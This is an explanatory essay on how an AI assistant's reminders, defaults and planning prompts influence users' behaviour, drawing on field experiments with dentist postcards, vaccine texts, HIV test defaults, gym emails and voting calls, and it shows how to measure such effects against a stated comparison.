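# How much an assistant's reminders and defaults can influence behavior, and how to measure it

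## What reminders, defaults and planning prompts are, and how their influence is measured

Reminders, defaults and planning prompts can change what people do without forbidding anything or paying anyone. Governments, employers and health systems have tested them in field experiments for decades, mostly through letters, phone calls and enrollment forms. An AI assistant that keeps a calendar, sends notifications and fills in forms for its user also uses reminders, defaults and planning prompts, often several times a day.

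One morning, an assistant reminds its user to return a tax form but doesn't mention the flu shot the user also meant to book that week. When the user later asks for more printer paper, the assistant prepares an order with one supplier already selected. The user could change the supplier with a single tap but confirms the order. In the evening, the assistant asks on which day, at what time and where the user will exercise. By bedtime, the user has mailed the form, forgotten the flu shot and scheduled a run for Thursday at seven. These outcomes alone don't show how much the assistant influenced the user, who might have remembered the form anyway and might have chosen the same supplier if none had been preselected.

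### The three channels

A reminder is a message that brings an action back to mind without changing the options or the money or effort they require. For example, an eight o'clock message about a tax form doesn't change when the form is due. Leaving out a reminder also affects attention. An assistant that mentions the tax form but not a flu shot the user has forgotten steers attention toward the form, whether or not anyone intended it.

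A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. With the printer paper, "doing nothing" means leaving the supplier field alone while confirming the order. (If the assistant places the order without asking, the assistant is the one that meets the supplier's default, though the consequences still fall on the user, as *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) points out.)

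A planning prompt is a request to state when, where or how one will carry out an intended action. It is meant to produce an implementation intention, the psychological term for an if-then plan that ties the action to a moment. Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, express such a plan as "if situation Y, then behavior X". The evening question about exercise is a planning prompt, and it presupposes that the user wants to exercise. Rogers, Milkman and colleagues (2015) note in *Beyond good intentions* that spelling out when and where does little for people who have no intention to act.

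Reminders, defaults and planning prompts are all nudges. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term in 2008 for changes to how a choice is presented that predictably alter behavior "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives" (quoted in DellaVigna and Linos, 2020, *RCTs to Scale*). This definition excludes bans, rewards and taxes. *Nudging healthcare professionals in clinical settings* also excludes withholding information. Leaving the flu shot off the assistant's list comes close to hiding the option if the user has no other list, but is only a missing reminder if the user keeps a separate one.

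Persuading someone by argument means changing what they think is worth doing. A message explaining how well the flu vaccine protects is an argument, while "your flu shot is due" is a reminder. Real letters often contain both. Coercion removes an option or punishes people for taking it. Incentives change the payoff. *Cash incentives versus defaults for HIV testing* (Montoy, Dow and Kaplan, 2018) reports a trial that directly compared incentives with defaults. Staff offered a rapid HIV test to 8,715 emergency-department patients, and the researchers randomized both the cash amount ($0, $1, $5 or $10) and the sentence staff used to offer the test. Ten dollars raised acceptance by 15 percentage points (pp), the difference between two rates. One dollar had no detectable effect. Changing the sentence so that patients had to decline the test, rather than ask for it, raised acceptance by 23.9 pp.

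The ways an assistant influences people are easier to define by what they change on the screen than by the mental process behind them. The classification in *The effectiveness of nudge-based physical activity interventions in frail older adults* does roughly this, placing defaults under the structure of a decision and reminders under assistance with it. Many accounts instead define nudges by mental process: defaults are supposed to work on automatic thinking, and arguments and incentives on deliberate thinking. That is an unsafe basis for classifying an assistant's behavior. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reviews evidence that people's susceptibility to nudges does not depend on whether they decide automatically or deliberately, or on whether they are told about the nudge, though it does depend on whether they already wanted the nudged option.

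### An entry the user did not ask for

Whether something counts as a default depends on the outcome of interest, so one has to name that outcome before asking what happens if the user does nothing. If an assistant blocks out Thursday at seven for a run, and the entry stays unless the user deletes it, the entry is a default for the contents of the calendar. It is not a default for running, because a user who does nothing does not run. For that outcome, the entry acts as a plan that the assistant wrote for the user, and as a reminder when the notification fires.

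The same problem arises in vaccination trials. *Interventions for COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* describes an Italian trial in which Tentori and colleagues sent 2,000 adults in their fifties one of two letters. One explained how to book a COVID-19 vaccination; the other gave the date, time and place of an appointment already booked for them and explained how to change it. *How can we promote vaccination of the mass population?* reports vaccination rates of 9.9% with the first letter and 13.1% with the second. The gain of 3.2 pp is far below the 23.9 pp from the HIV test offer. The two trials differ in many ways, but one clear difference is that emergency department patients who said nothing were tested, whereas Italians who did nothing still had to travel to their appointment.

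*Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations on Adherence* reports an American trial that mixed the channels further. A health system had ordered its staff to get vaccinated by a deadline, and one of two groups of staff who had not complied received text messages announcing a default appointment date. The order was coercion, but it applied to everyone in the trial. The text was a reminder and the appointment was a default, so separating their effects would require a third group that received a text without an appointment.

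### Influence as a difference between two policies

Influence is the difference between what people do under one way of running a channel and what the same people would have done under a stated alternative. If A and B are two such policies (A might be "remind the user of every task due this week"), and Y(A) and Y(B) are the shares of users who act under each, then

influence of A relative to B = Y(A) − Y(B).

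Researchers can't observe the same user at the same time both with and without a reminder or default. Instead, they can randomly split a large group of users in two and give the reminder or default to only one half. The halves otherwise differ only by chance, so the behavior of one can be used to estimate what the other would have done. This comparison measures an average effect, which can hide opposite effects on different people. For example, if a default leads ten people to choose a supplier and irritates ten others into leaving it, the average effect is zero.

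The measured influence depends heavily on the choice of B. Among the patients whom the HIV trial offered no money, 38.0% accepted a test when they had to ask for it (opt-in), 51.3% when staff asked "Would you like a test today?" (active choice), and 65.9% when told "You will be tested unless you decline" (opt-out). The influence of the opt-out sentence is therefore 27.9 pp compared with opt-in and 14.6 pp compared with an active choice. Both figures are correct, but treating the full 65.9% as influence would overstate it, since more than half of the patients who accepted under opt-out would have accepted under opt-in too. Similarly, if 90% of users keep an assistant's preselected supplier, we can tell almost nothing about the default's influence without knowing what they would have picked otherwise.

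Active choice, which requires people to state a preference, is not a fully neutral comparison because it still needs a rule for those who don't answer. Carroll, Choi and colleagues, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied an American company that required new employees to state within 30 days whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. About 5% never returned the form, and the company treated them as having said no. After three months, 69% of the employees required to choose were in the plan, against 41% of those hired a year later, who had to phone to enroll. This was a natural experiment without randomization, and the company changed other features of the plan at the same time, though Carroll, Choi and colleagues think those changes worked against their finding. The gap narrowed to 5 percentage points after 42 months, so an estimate of influence should state when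 it was measured as well as what alternative it was compared with.

A message's effect is usually measured against no message or a neutral one. Rogers and colleagues describe a trial in which more than 3,000 employees received a letter with the times and place of free flu shots at work. Some letters also had a box in which to write the date and time the employee planned to go. Uptake was 33% without the box and 37% with it. This difference of 4 percentage points is the effect of adding the box to a letter that was already a reminder. The trial had no group without a letter, so it didn't measure the effect of the letter itself. *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders* describes a larger study of flu-vaccine texts, in which 19 groups received different messages and a holdout group received none. A substudy compared two wordings with each other. If the two had performed identically,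 only a comparison with the holdout group could have shown whether they worked.

The voting trial by Nickerson and Rogers shows how easily the comparison slips. Before the 2008 Democratic primary in Pennsylvania they assigned 287,228 registered voters to one of four conditions:

| Phone call | Turnout | Difference from no call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | – |
| Reminder and encouragement | 42.8% | −0.1 pp |
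| The same, plus "do you intend to vote?" | 43.4% | +0.5 pp |
| The same, plus three questions about the voter's plan | 43.8% | +0.9 pp |

The planning call gained 0.9 pp over no call and 1.0 pp over the plain reminder, but only 0.4 pp over the call that asked about intentions, a gap too small to distinguish from chance in this trial. In their later review, Rogers and colleagues conclude that the planning questions made a typical call more than twice as effective, where "typical" means the call that asked about intentions. The plain reminder can't be the baseline for that comparison because it had no measurable effect.

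### Everyone assigned, and those the treatment reached

The doubling in that review refers to figures of 2.0 and 4.1 pp, several times larger than those in the table. They come from the same trial and answer another question. Callers reached only 23.0% of the people on the planning list. The 0.9 pp is the effect of assignment: it compares everyone on the list, reached or not, with everyone in the no-call group. Statisticians call this the intent-to-treat effect. To estimate the effect on those who took up the treatment, here by answering the phone, one divides by the share reached:

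0.9 pp ÷ 0.23 ≈ 3.9 pp.

Nickerson and Rogers report 4.1 pp, and rounding in the 0.9 is enough to explain the gap.

The division assumes that an unanswered call changed nothing. This is reasonable for a ringing phone but less safe for an assistant's notifications, since a banner that the user swipes away may still have reminded them. The 4.1 pp also does not describe the 77% whom nobody reached, because people who answer calls from strangers may respond differently from people who do not. The calculation is sound only because it starts from the randomized groups. Comparing users who opened a notification with users who ignored it would mostly measure existing differences between those users.

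A campaign deciding whether to dial a million similar numbers should expect about 9,000 extra votes, based on the effect of assignment, not 41,000. The larger figure is useful for judging how strongly the planning questions affect people who hear them. For defaults, the two figures tend to be close because everyone who reaches the form or the offer encounters the default. This may partly explain why defaults look so strong compared with letters, many of which go unopened.

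### Points, percentages and standard deviations

Even when the comparison and the population are settled, the same result can look large or small depending on its units. *Following through on Good Intentions* (Milkman, Beshears and colleagues, 2012) tested a planning prompt on employees overdue for a colonoscopy. Over seven months, 7.2% of those who got the prompt had the procedure, against 6.2% of the control group, a gain of 1 percentage point or a relative increase of 16%. The box on the flu-shot letter raised the vaccination rate by 4 percentage points, but from a base of 33%, so the relative increase was only 12%.

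Researchers who pool many studies often use a third scale, Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations of the outcome. If a group's daily step counts have a standard deviation of 3,000, a prompt that adds 300 steps has a d of 0.1. The best-known pooled figure for nudges is d = 0.43, from a 2022 meta-analysis of 447 effects. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes it as 43% of a standard deviation. Critics of the figure include Data Colada, a blog on research methods. A fraction of a standard deviation is hard to interpret for someone who wants to know how many more users will book a flu shot.

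A formula turns it into rates. It uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so that a rate of 50% means odds of 1 and a rate of 10% means odds of 1/9. *d_to_r*, a help page for statistical software, gives the conversion as

log odds ratio = d × π / √3.

The conversion assumes that a person takes a yes-or-no action when an underlying inclination crosses a threshold. If the inclination follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose standard deviation in its basic form is π/√3, or about 1.81, then a shift of d standard deviations changes the log odds of acting by about 1.81 times d. The result is an approximation, as CRAN's *Converting Between r, d, and Odds Ratios* notes, because nobody observes the inclination itself.

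For d = 0.43, the log odds ratio is 0.43 × 1.81 = 0.78, and the odds ratio is e^0.78, or 2.18. If 50% of people would have acted anyway, the odds rise from 1 to 2.18, which is a rate of 2.18/3.18, or about 69%. If 10% would have, the odds rise from 0.111 to 0.242, a rate of about 20%. If 90% would have, the rate rises to 95%. The same effect size can therefore mean a gain of 19, 10 or 5 percentage points, depending on the starting rate.

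The formula can also convert a percentage-point gain into d. DellaVigna and Linos found an average gain of 1.4 pp in 126 trials by two American government "nudge units", excluding default changes. On average, 17.2% of people in the control groups acted. An increase from 17.2% to 18.6% multiplies the odds by 1.10. Dividing the log of that ratio, 0.095, by 1.81 gives a d of about 0.05, an eighth of 0.43. The table shows the effects from this range of trials on all three scales.

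| Trial and comparison | Rates | Points | Relative | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DellaVigna and Linos: government nudges, average | 17.2% → 18.6% | 1.4 | 8% | 0.05 |
| Milkman and colleagues: colonoscopy letter, planning prompt added | 6.2% → 7.2% | 1.0 | 16% | 0.09 |
| Rogers and colleagues: flu-shot letter, planning prompt added | 33% → 37% | 4 | 12% | 0.10 |
| *How can we promote vaccination of the mass population?*: prebooked appointment against booking instructions | 9.9% → 13.1% | 3.2 | 32% | 0.17 |
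| Montoy and colleagues: HIV test, opt-out against opt-in, no cash | 38.0% → 65.9% | 27.9 | 73% | 0.63 |

One planning prompt's effect is four times the other's in percentage points, but the two effects are nearly equal in d. That makes d the better scale for comparing how well a channel works in different settings. Percentage points are more useful for showing how many people changed their behavior. Among 100,000 users, a gain of 1.4 pp means that 1,400 people did something they would not otherwise have done, even though a d of 0.05 may look small.

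## How reminders work and how much they change

People often fail to do something they intend to do because it isn't on their mind when they could do it. Economists call this limited attention. Suppose a patient decides in spring to see the dentist in the autumn, but is then busy with work and family and doesn't think of it until the practice sends a postcard. The patient may call at once if the postcard arrives while the practice is open, but may forget again by Monday if it arrives on a Saturday evening.

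Altmann and Traxler (2014), in *Nudges at the Dentist*, turn this account into a small model. A patient thinks of calling with some probability, π. A patient who does think of it calls if the expected benefits of a check-up outweigh the trouble of arranging and attending one. If w is the share of patients for whom they do, then

share who call = π × w.

A reminder raises π to π′ and doesn't change w, so its effect is (π′ − π) × w. It has no effect on people who don't want a check-up, because their w is zero, or on people who would have remembered anyway, because their π is already 1. Patients with good reasons to wait can ignore the reminder.

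*Getting to the Top of Mind* (Karlan, McConnell and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes forgetting from impatience. Someone who puts off saving because they would rather spend hasn't forgotten to save, and in standard models of impatience a reminder doesn't change their behavior. The paper illustrates forgetting with a concert three months away. A fan intends to save for the ticket but sometimes forgets the concert when deciding what to spend, and then has to borrow money or miss it. If forgetting is the problem, a message that mentions the concert should work better than one that only says "save", because it reminds the fan why they are saving.

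In the model in *Nudging with information* (Calzolari and Nardotto, 2011), people are certain to pay attention when a reminder arrives, but their chance of forgetting then rises back to its usual level. Most of the response should therefore come soon after the reminder.

### Forgetting, or something else?

Calzolari and Nardotto tested their model at a university gym in Bologna, where they sent some members a weekly email for up to six months. The email only reminded members that they could come and exercise. In the 24 hours after each email, the chance of a visit rose by about 7 percentage points. The later, published version, *Effective Reminders* (Calzolari and Nardotto, 2017), reports that members responded to each new email within hours.

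Over a month, this added about one visit to an average of nine. Members who had been going less often than average made 1.9 more visits (an increase of over 25%), while frequent visitors showed no detectable change. This fits the account if infrequent visitors are the ones who forget, but frequent visitors also have less room to go more often. The monthly figures compare only 50 members who received emails with 94 who did not, and the second group included people who had used the gym the year before. Chance and differences between the years could therefore have affected the results.

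A larger trial found a smaller effect. Habla and Muller (2021), in *Experimental evidence of limited attention at the gym*, emailed a randomly chosen half of 2,463 members of a Swedish health club every week for three months. Visits rose by 13%, and by 16% among infrequent visitors. Since members typically came about once a week, 13% is roughly one extra visit every two months. The club's booking records suggest a limit to what reminders can do. Members canceled 42% of the classes they had booked, mostly on the day, and missed another 5% without canceling. Only the missed classes look like forgetting, since canceling is a decision, although members may also have forgotten to book classes.

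Reminders may restore motivation as well as attention. In Bologna, the emails had a strong effect until a member's visits had made up for the price of the membership. Calzolari and Nardotto (2011) attribute this to the emails also reminding members of the money they had already spent. If so, part of the effect came from renewed motivation, which the simple model leaves out.

The trial by Altmann and Traxler tests more directly whether people lack attention or information. It covered 817 patients who were overdue for a check-up with a dentist in Bonn. Some came due twice, which made 1,227 occasions, and on each one the researchers randomly assigned the patient to one of six groups. One group got no card, one got a neutral card asking them to make an appointment, and four got cards that also described the benefits of prevention or the harm from neglecting it. Within 30 days, 8.9% of patients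 without a card had called the practice, compared with 19.3% of those with one.

The neutral card had the highest response, 23.0%, though the differences between the cards were small enough to be chance. If patients had stayed away because they underrated check-ups, the informative cards should have done better than the neutral one. Every card also showed the dentist's phone number, which could have helped by saving patients from looking it up. Altmann and Traxler think this mattered little, and cite a British trial in which adding contact details to a reminder made no difference.

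Patients with private insurance, who typically pay more for a check-up, hardly responded to any of the cards. The model predicts this for a group with a low w. (In Germany the privately insured also differ from other patients in income and occupation, so cost may not be the whole reason.)

### Savers with a goal and ordinary bank customers

If reminders mainly restore intentions, they should do more for people who have already committed to a goal. Savings trials broadly support this. Karlan and colleagues studied bank customers in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines who had just opened an account meant for a savings goal. These customers were unusually motivated, since only 23% of those offered the account in the Philippines opened one. The banks sent monthly reminders by text message or letter to a random selection of them. The reminders raised the likelihood of reaching the goal by 3% and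 the amount saved at the bank by 6%. Messages that named the customer's own goal, such as school fees, were twice as effective as messages that did not, as the concert example would suggest.

Karlan, McConnell and colleagues are more cautious about the theory in the later version of the study, *Getting to the Top of the Mind*. They report that messages mentioning both the goal and the financial reward for reaching it worked particularly well. They found no evidence that extra reminders to customers who had fallen behind had any additional effect, and conclude that the results don't fit neatly into existing models.

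*Can reminder emails compel Americans to save?* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, with customers who had made no such commitment. The researchers randomly assigned 1,925,785 customers of an American bank to one of seven two-month email campaigns or to no campaign. All of them had a savings account and had agreed to receive marketing messages. In a given month, about 9.8% of customers without the emails made a one-time deposit into savings. The campaigns raised that share by an average of 0.05 percentage points, and the best one raised it by 0.13 percentage points. Sending the best campaign to everyone would have produced an estimated $6.1 million to $9.9 million in extra savings, or three to five dollars per customer.

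The weak result probably reflects the medium as well as the audience, since people leave many marketing emails unopened. The trial also can't show whether well-timed emails work better than frequent ones. Two of the campaigns sent an email the day after a customer received a deposit of $300 or more, when there was new money to move. The most successful campaign sent an email every Friday, congratulating customers who had saved that week and reminding those who had not. But the bank limited how many emails a customer could receive within 48 hours, which blocked almost 40% of the emails that deposits should have triggered. Customers in the Friday campaign received 4.7 emails a month, compared with 0.6 in the deposit campaigns.

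### Ten points at the dentist, one at the pharmacy

The largest of these trials tested vaccination reminders. In *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (2024), Milkman, Ellis and colleagues studied 3,662,548 patients of CVS, an American pharmacy chain, who had all completed their first course of COVID-19 vaccination. A megastudy tests many interventions at once on the same population. In November 2022, eight groups of patients received a text message about the new booster and another a week later, while a ninth group received neither.

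Within 30 days, 5.09% of the patients who received no messages got a booster at CVS. The messages raised this by an average of 1.05 percentage points, or 21%. The wording made little difference, as the best and worst of the eight versions were only 0.26 percentage points apart. One version offered a free round trip to the pharmacy. It did no better than the basic message, although behavioral scientists and laypeople had both predicted that it would do better than other reminders. Transport was apparently not much of an obstacle for people who had been vaccinated before.

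The messages also raised flu vaccinations by 0.34 percentage points, a relative increase of 8%, although none mentioned flu. Some patients who came in for the booster may have had both shots on the same visit. Counting only the action named in a reminder can therefore miss part of its effect. The increase in boosters is not purely an effect of reminding, because every version also included the argument that boosters help prevent infection and severe illness.

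Mailed reminders about medication had an effect of similar size. *The effect of interactive reminders on medication adherence* (2017) describes a trial with 46,581 insured Americans, some of whom received a letter once a month for three months. Judging by prescription refills, the letters raised adherence by 0.95 percentage points while they were arriving and by 0.98 percentage points in the three months afterward. In the first period, the gain came mainly from letters that asked people to predict how well they would take their medication or to commit to a level of adherence, and the plain reminder contributed little. Quickly fading attention could explain this, because many patients have to take a pill every day and a monthly letter rarely arrives at the right moment. But fading attention alone doesn't explain why the plain reminder helped in the later period.

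The dentist's postcard thus had ten times the effect, in percentage points, of the pharmacy's text. The starting rates explain little of the gap, since they were fairly close, at 8.9% and 5.1%, and the dental effect is still more than four times as large on the d scale, which adjusts for them (0.49 against 0.11). The share of patients who attended a check-up within 30 days also rose by about 10 pp, so the gap isn't due to phoning a dentist being easier than getting vaccinated.

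We can use the model to find a better explanation. Suppose that each message reached everyone and brought the action to mind, so that π′ = 1. Then the share who acted after a reminder is w, the share who were willing. Dividing the share who acted without a reminder by w gives π, the share of willing people who would have remembered on their own.

| | Dentist | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Acted without a reminder (π × w) | 8.9% | 5.1% |
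| Acted with a reminder (w) | 19.3% | 6.1% |
| Willing people who would have remembered anyway (π) | 46% | 83% |
| Willing people who needed the reminder (1 − π) | 54% | 17% |
| Gain | 10.4 pp | 1.05 pp |

On these assumptions, the dentist's patients were about three times as likely as the pharmacy's to be willing, and the willing ones were about three times as likely to need a reminder. Together, these differences produce the tenfold gap. The assumptions are generous, particularly for the texts. If many patients never read the texts, the pharmacy had more willing but forgetful patients than the table implies.

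Both differences make sense given who received the messages. The dentist's patients had been with the practice for 3.6 years on average. Most had public insurance, which covered check-ups in full and gave a discount on later treatment for regular attendance. Patients entered the trial only once they were overdue, which left out many patients who keep track of their own check-ups. The pharmacy's messages went to a much broader group. By mid-November 2022 only 11% of Americans had received the booster, though health authorities recommended it for all vaccinated adults. Many of the others had probably heard of it and decided against it, and those who wanted it had plenty of other prompts.

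The dental figure is also much less certain, because only 192 of the 1,227 cases had no card. The true gain could plausibly be from 6 to 15 pp. By day 100 the gap had narrowed to 7.8 pp (33.8% with a card, 26.0% without), so some patients who called early would have called later anyway.

An assistant that reminds people of overdue tasks they put on their own list is more like the dentist. If it suggests things they never said they wanted to do, the pharmacy and bank results are a better guide.

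### Annoyance and opting out

Reminders cost almost nothing to send, but they take up the recipient's time and attention and can cause guilt or irritation. Damgaard and Gravert (2016), in *The hidden costs of nudging*, measured this by counting how many people left a mailing list. A Danish charity emailed 17,391 past donors to ask for a gift. A week later, it sent a reminder to a randomly chosen half of them, leaving out anyone who had already given or unsubscribed. The reminder raised the share who gave from 0.35% to 0.53% and the share who unsubscribed from 2.1% to 3.7%.

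The group that received the reminder had 16 more donors and 132 more unsubscribers, or about eight lost subscribers for each additional donor. The increase in donors could be due to chance, but the increase in unsubscribers is too large for that. Part of the increase in unsubscribers occurred because the second email gave people another chance to click the unsubscribe link. The timing of the donations again fits the attention account, since nearly all of them came on the day of an email or the day after, with no rush before the deadline.

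A second experiment, with about 43,000 past donors, examined why people unsubscribe. The charity told one group that it usually sends one email a month, and another that it would send only one in the next three months. The unsubscribe rate was 0.49% in the first group and 0.30% in the second, a reduction of 39%. The emails were otherwise the same, so some people must have unsubscribed to avoid future messages, not just because the current one annoyed them.

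Damgaard and Gravert use the unsubscription rate to estimate that, for a recipient who does not give, the annoyance of each email is equivalent to losing about $2.35. People who unsubscribe give up the chance of being reminded at a time when they would like to donate, so the annoyance they expect must outweigh the value of that chance. By these estimates, an email leaves the average recipient about 30 cents worse off, even after counting the satisfaction of those who give, while the charity gains 18 cents.

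The $2.35 estimate depends heavily on the model, which assumes that every email is equally annoying to every recipient and that people plan a year ahead. Only about one recipient in 200 unsubscribed, and if those people were unusually irritable, the average cost is lower. The charity's records support this possibility. Its unsubscription rate fell steadily over two years, perhaps because the people who most disliked the emails left first.

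Irritation also seems to depend on what the message is for. At the gym in Bologna, only two members opted out of the weekly emails. They had paid to exercise, and the emails helped them do it, whereas the charity was asking for money.

An assistant has more to lose than a charity when someone opts out. A donor who unsubscribes stops getting one organization's emails, but a user who silences an assistant's notifications may miss the reminders about the tax form and the flu shot as well. Suppose an extra reminder raises the chance that the user completes a task by g and the chance that the user silences the assistant by m, and that silencing it means L fewer completed tasks in the future. If all tasks matter equally, the reminder is worth sending only if

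g > m × L.

In the charity's first experiment, g was 0.18 pp and m was 1.5 pp, so the reminder would pass this test only if L were below about 0.12. With a gain as large as the dentist's and the same opt-out rate, it would pass if L were below about 7. The test doesn't count the annoyance of users who keep their notifications on.

To keep its user's attention, an assistant therefore has to limit reminders to tasks the user wants to do and is likely to forget. In doing so, it also decides which intentions the user will be reminded of. The American bank's email system already did this on a small scale by dropping the reminder to save when a customer's deposits triggered messages that the bank ranked higher.

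## When asking people to make a plan changes what they do

A reminder helps only if it reaches people when they can act on it. A planning prompt asks people to decide in advance when and where they will act, so that the moment itself reminds them. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, who introduced the term "implementation intention" for these if-then plans in 1993, distinguished them from goal intentions, which only name an outcome, such as getting fit. A plan for that goal might be "If I finish work on Thursday, then I will put on my running shoes." In Gollwitzer's account, making the plan links the situation to the action in memory. When the situation arises, the person starts to act without having to decide again when they may be tired or busy.

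Laboratory experiments support this. *Implementation Intentions*, by the design consultant Yu-kai Chou, describes one set in which people who had made such a plan responded faster to the cue even while doing another demanding task, and did no worse on that task. This suggests that plans do more than make people think harder about their goal, because the second task should have interfered with that thinking.

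Making a plan can also help people deal with practical obstacles and feel committed to following through. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a woman who wants a flu shot. While planning it, she realizes that the trip takes an hour, so she blocks out the time and asks colleagues to cover for her. She would also feel uncomfortable breaking the commitment she has made, though she can do so without penalty. Under a binding commitment, she might lose a deposit if she didn't go. Telling someone else about the plan adds some social pressure. The voters in the Pennsylvania trial told their plans to a caller, while the employees in the flu-shot trial wrote theirs on a letter that nobody collected.

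### Small studies and large trials

Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) averaged 94 tests and found an effect of d = 0.65. A 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66 for different kinds of outcome, with behavior at the bottom. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions* gives the average across all outcomes as 0.36, or 0.15 after a strict correction for publication bias.

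The effects were larger when people were highly motivated, when the plan had an if-then form (0.43, against 0.29 for other plans, according to Chou) and when people had rehearsed it (0.45 against 0.33). The higher averages come from cognitive outcomes, which include reaction times in laboratory tasks, and emotional outcomes, which depend heavily on what people say they feel. Both are weak evidence of whether someone books a flu shot. Even the behavioral studies often relied on self-reports, as Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011) point out in *Using implementation intentions prompts to enhance influenza vaccination rates*. Many were also small or lost a large share of their participants.

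Early studies often gave the planning group other help too. Rogers and colleagues describe a study of tetanus shots at Yale in which 28% of students who were urged to find a time in their weekly schedule got the shot, compared with 3% of those who received only encouragement and information. But the planners also got a list of clinic times and a map showing the health center, so we can't credit the whole gap to planning.

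The flu-shot trial by Milkman and colleagues avoided this problem because every letter gave the clinic times and location, and the researchers counted vaccinations from clinic records. Adding a box for the date and time raised the vaccination rate by about 4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.5 to 7.8 points. If the effect had matched the meta-analysis's average for behavior, the rate would have risen from 33% to about 45%, a gain almost three times as large.

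A third version of the letter, with a box for the date alone, raised the rate by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. This version went only to workplaces with clinics on several days. At those workplaces, the box for date and time added between 1.7 and 4.3 points, depending on the statistical adjustments, which could also be due to chance. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether a plan has to include a time as well as a date.

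The voting trial suggests who benefits from a planning prompt. Nickerson and Rogers found that the planning call raised turnout from 40.7% to 42.7% among people who were the only eligible voter in their household. It had no detectable effect in households with two or three eligible voters. People who lived with other voters were less likely to answer "don't know" to the planning questions, which suggests that many had already made a plan for voting. Among the lone voters, turnout was also 1.8 points higher with the planning call than with a call that only asked about intentions, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. This is the trial's best evidence that the planning questions themselves mattered, though the researchers hadn't predicted that the effect would differ by household size.

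The voting result is also largely unreplicated, according to *Implementation Intentions, Information, and Voter Turnout* (Anderson, Loewen and McGregor, 2018). In the paper's online experiment during the 2015 Canadian election, planning questions raised turnout only among people who had also received information on how to vote. Some people may need to know what voting involves before they can make a useful plan.

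### Seven visits planned, two made

*The limits of simple implementation intentions* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of a planning prompt on 877 members of a private gym in the American Midwest. Half marked the hour of each workout they planned on a grid of the next 13 days. The other half filled in a similar grid with the workouts they remembered from the previous two weeks. Everyone received $20, and the gym's check-in system recorded their visits.

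Members who made a plan visited 2.3 times on average, and the others visited 2.6 times. Allowing for chance and for earlier attendance, the prompt could have raised visits by 2% at most. That is well below the 13% gain from weekly emails at the Swedish health club, although that trial ran for three months. Planning had no benefit even for members who had said it might help them go more often.

The members took the task seriously. Nine in ten planned at least one visit, and they were more than twice as likely to come on a planned day as on another day. But they planned 7.0 visits on average, three times as many as they made. The plans predicted when people would go but didn't make them go more often. A member who always comes on Tuesdays will plan a Tuesday visit when asked, but would have come that day anyway.

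Carrera and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. People can always exercise later, so missing one session may not seem to matter. Members may already have had routines that the plan only described. Falling behind an ambitious schedule may have discouraged them. Or the plans may have increased visits on the chosen days but reduced them on the others. For example, if planning made a member 5 points more likely to come on each of seven planned days but 6 points less likely on each of the other six, total visits would hardly change.

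### One-time and repeated actions

These explanations suggest that planning prompts help with one-time actions that people have few chances to take, and do little for actions they can repeat at any time. The flu-shot trial fits this. At workplaces where the clinic was open for only one day, the box for date and time raised vaccinations by 7.9 to 9.5 percentage points, much more than at workplaces with several clinic days. Employees who forgot that day missed the free shot at work. However, Milkman and colleagues noticed this difference only afterward, and the workplaces may have differed in other ways.

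People need only one flu shot a season, which also leaves less room for a plan to just move the behavior from one time or place to another. The researchers used insurance claims for 2,629 of the employees to check for shots they got elsewhere. In this group, the prompt raised vaccinations at work by 6.0 points and vaccinations anywhere by 5.5, so only about half a point of the increase at work came from people who would otherwise have had the shot somewhere else.

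*Effectiveness of Planning Prompts on Organizations’ Likelihood to File Their Overdue Taxes* (Robitaille, House and Mazar, 2021) reports a trial with the government of Ontario. In each of two years, the trial covered more than 6,000 organizations that were late in filing an annual payroll-tax return. Some received the standard late notice, which told them to file immediately. Others got a letter that listed the steps for how and where to file and gave a date ten days away. The new letter raised the share filing by that date from 16.1% to 22.5% in the first year and from 20.7% to 28.8% in the second.

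About 1,500 organizations were late in both years, and the letter worked at least as well for those that had received it before. But organizations that got it in the first year were just as likely to miss the next year's deadline as those that got the standard notice. *Are Repeat Nudges Effective?*, in Behavioral Scientist, notes that recipients had a year to forget the first letter, and that a different employee may have opened the second. Neither advantage applies to an assistant that asks the same person to plan every evening.

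The tax trial can't show how much of the effect came from planning, because the letter supplied a plan instead of asking for one and added a deadline that the standard notice lacked. Most of the gain came before that deadline, as one would expect if the deadline caused much of it.

| Trial and action | Opportunity to act | Gain from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Milkman and colleagues: flu shot, one-day clinics | One day | 7.9 to 9.5 pp |
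| Milkman and colleagues: flu shot, other clinics | Several days | 1.7 to 4.3 pp (could be chance) |
| Nickerson and Rogers: voting | One day | 0.9 pp (4.1 pp among those reached) |
| Milkman and colleagues: colonoscopy | Any time over seven months | 1.0 pp |
| Robitaille and colleagues: overdue tax return | Ten days to the new date | 6.4 and 8.1 pp |
| Carrera and colleagues: gym visits | Every day for two weeks | None (0.3 fewer visits, could be chance) |

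The colonoscopy trial is hard to reconcile with the idea that prompts work only when the opportunity is brief. Employees could schedule the procedure whenever they liked, yet the prompt had about the same effect in standard deviations as the one on the flu-shot letter. The tax trial suggests that prompts can also work for recurring actions, as long as each occasion is a separate task with its own date. The gym may differ because no single visit had to happen. That would also explain why exercise studies disagree. Carrera and colleagues point out that some of the best earlier evidence for planning came from an experiment in which people planned a single exercise session.

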